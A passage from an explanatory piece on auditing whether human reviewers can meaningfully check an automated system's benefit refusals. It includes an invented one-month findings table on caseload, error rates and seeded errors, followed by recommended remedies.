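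The benefits office's auditor should therefore interview every reviewer in private, speak to some who have left, and compare what they report with appraisals, targets and logs. Questions about specific events work better than asking whether people feel pressured. The auditor might ask what happened the last time someone fell behind, whether the reviewer has approved a refusal they doubted, and what a manager said after the reviewer's most recent override. The auditor might also ask whether managers ever talk about correct decisions. Day repeatedly asked how Cigna measured quality and how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions, and said nobody would answer the second question.

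### Findings for the benefits office

An auditor could report all of this on one page. The findings below are invented and cover one month in which ten reviewers approved or overrode 12,000 recommended refusals.

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a standard? | Written specification: catch 80% of wrong refusals, reverse at most 1% of correct ones | Yes |
| How much time was there? | 72,000 minutes for 12,000 cases, with no absences | Six minutes a case at most |
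| How much time did the job take? | Timed trial: ten minutes on average | 48,000 minutes too few |
| Could reviewers see the reasons? | A second reviewer could reconstruct 17 of 20 refusals | Mostly. Three records did not link to the payslip |
| How many errors did the system make? | 18 in a random sample of 600 | 3%, with a range of 1.9% to 4.7% |
| What did overrides show? | 220 overrides, of which 180 were right | About half of the errors caught, if 3% were wrong |
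| Did reviewers catch seeded errors? | 30 of 60 | 50%, with a range of 38% to 62%. The standard was not met |
| Could others have done better? | Outsiders caught 31 of 60 at six minutes a case and 48 of 60 at ten | Not in the time given |
| Were reviewers under pressure? | Eight of ten had approved refusals they doubted in order to keep up. None reported threats | Yes, from the caseload |

The reviewers could not have met the standard in the time they had. The logs show no reviewer with substantial unused time, and there are no grounds for disciplining anyone for missed errors. The head of operations assigned 600 cases a day to ten people and is responsible for the shortfall.

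Within a week, reviewers should be getting no more than 288 cases a day in total, starting with the riskiest. The other refusals should wait until someone can review them, and those claimants should be told about the delay.

Within three months, 21 reviewers should be at work each day, or a new timed trial should show that a better tool lets fewer people meet the standard. Every income figure should also link to its payslip by then.

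**People already affected.** About 180 of the month's 11,780 approved refusals probably went to people who were entitled to the benefit. These refusals should be re-examined, beginning with the riskiest, and any money owed should be paid without waiting for an appeal.

**Next audit.** Repeat the seeded errors after six months, or sooner if the supplier updates the system.
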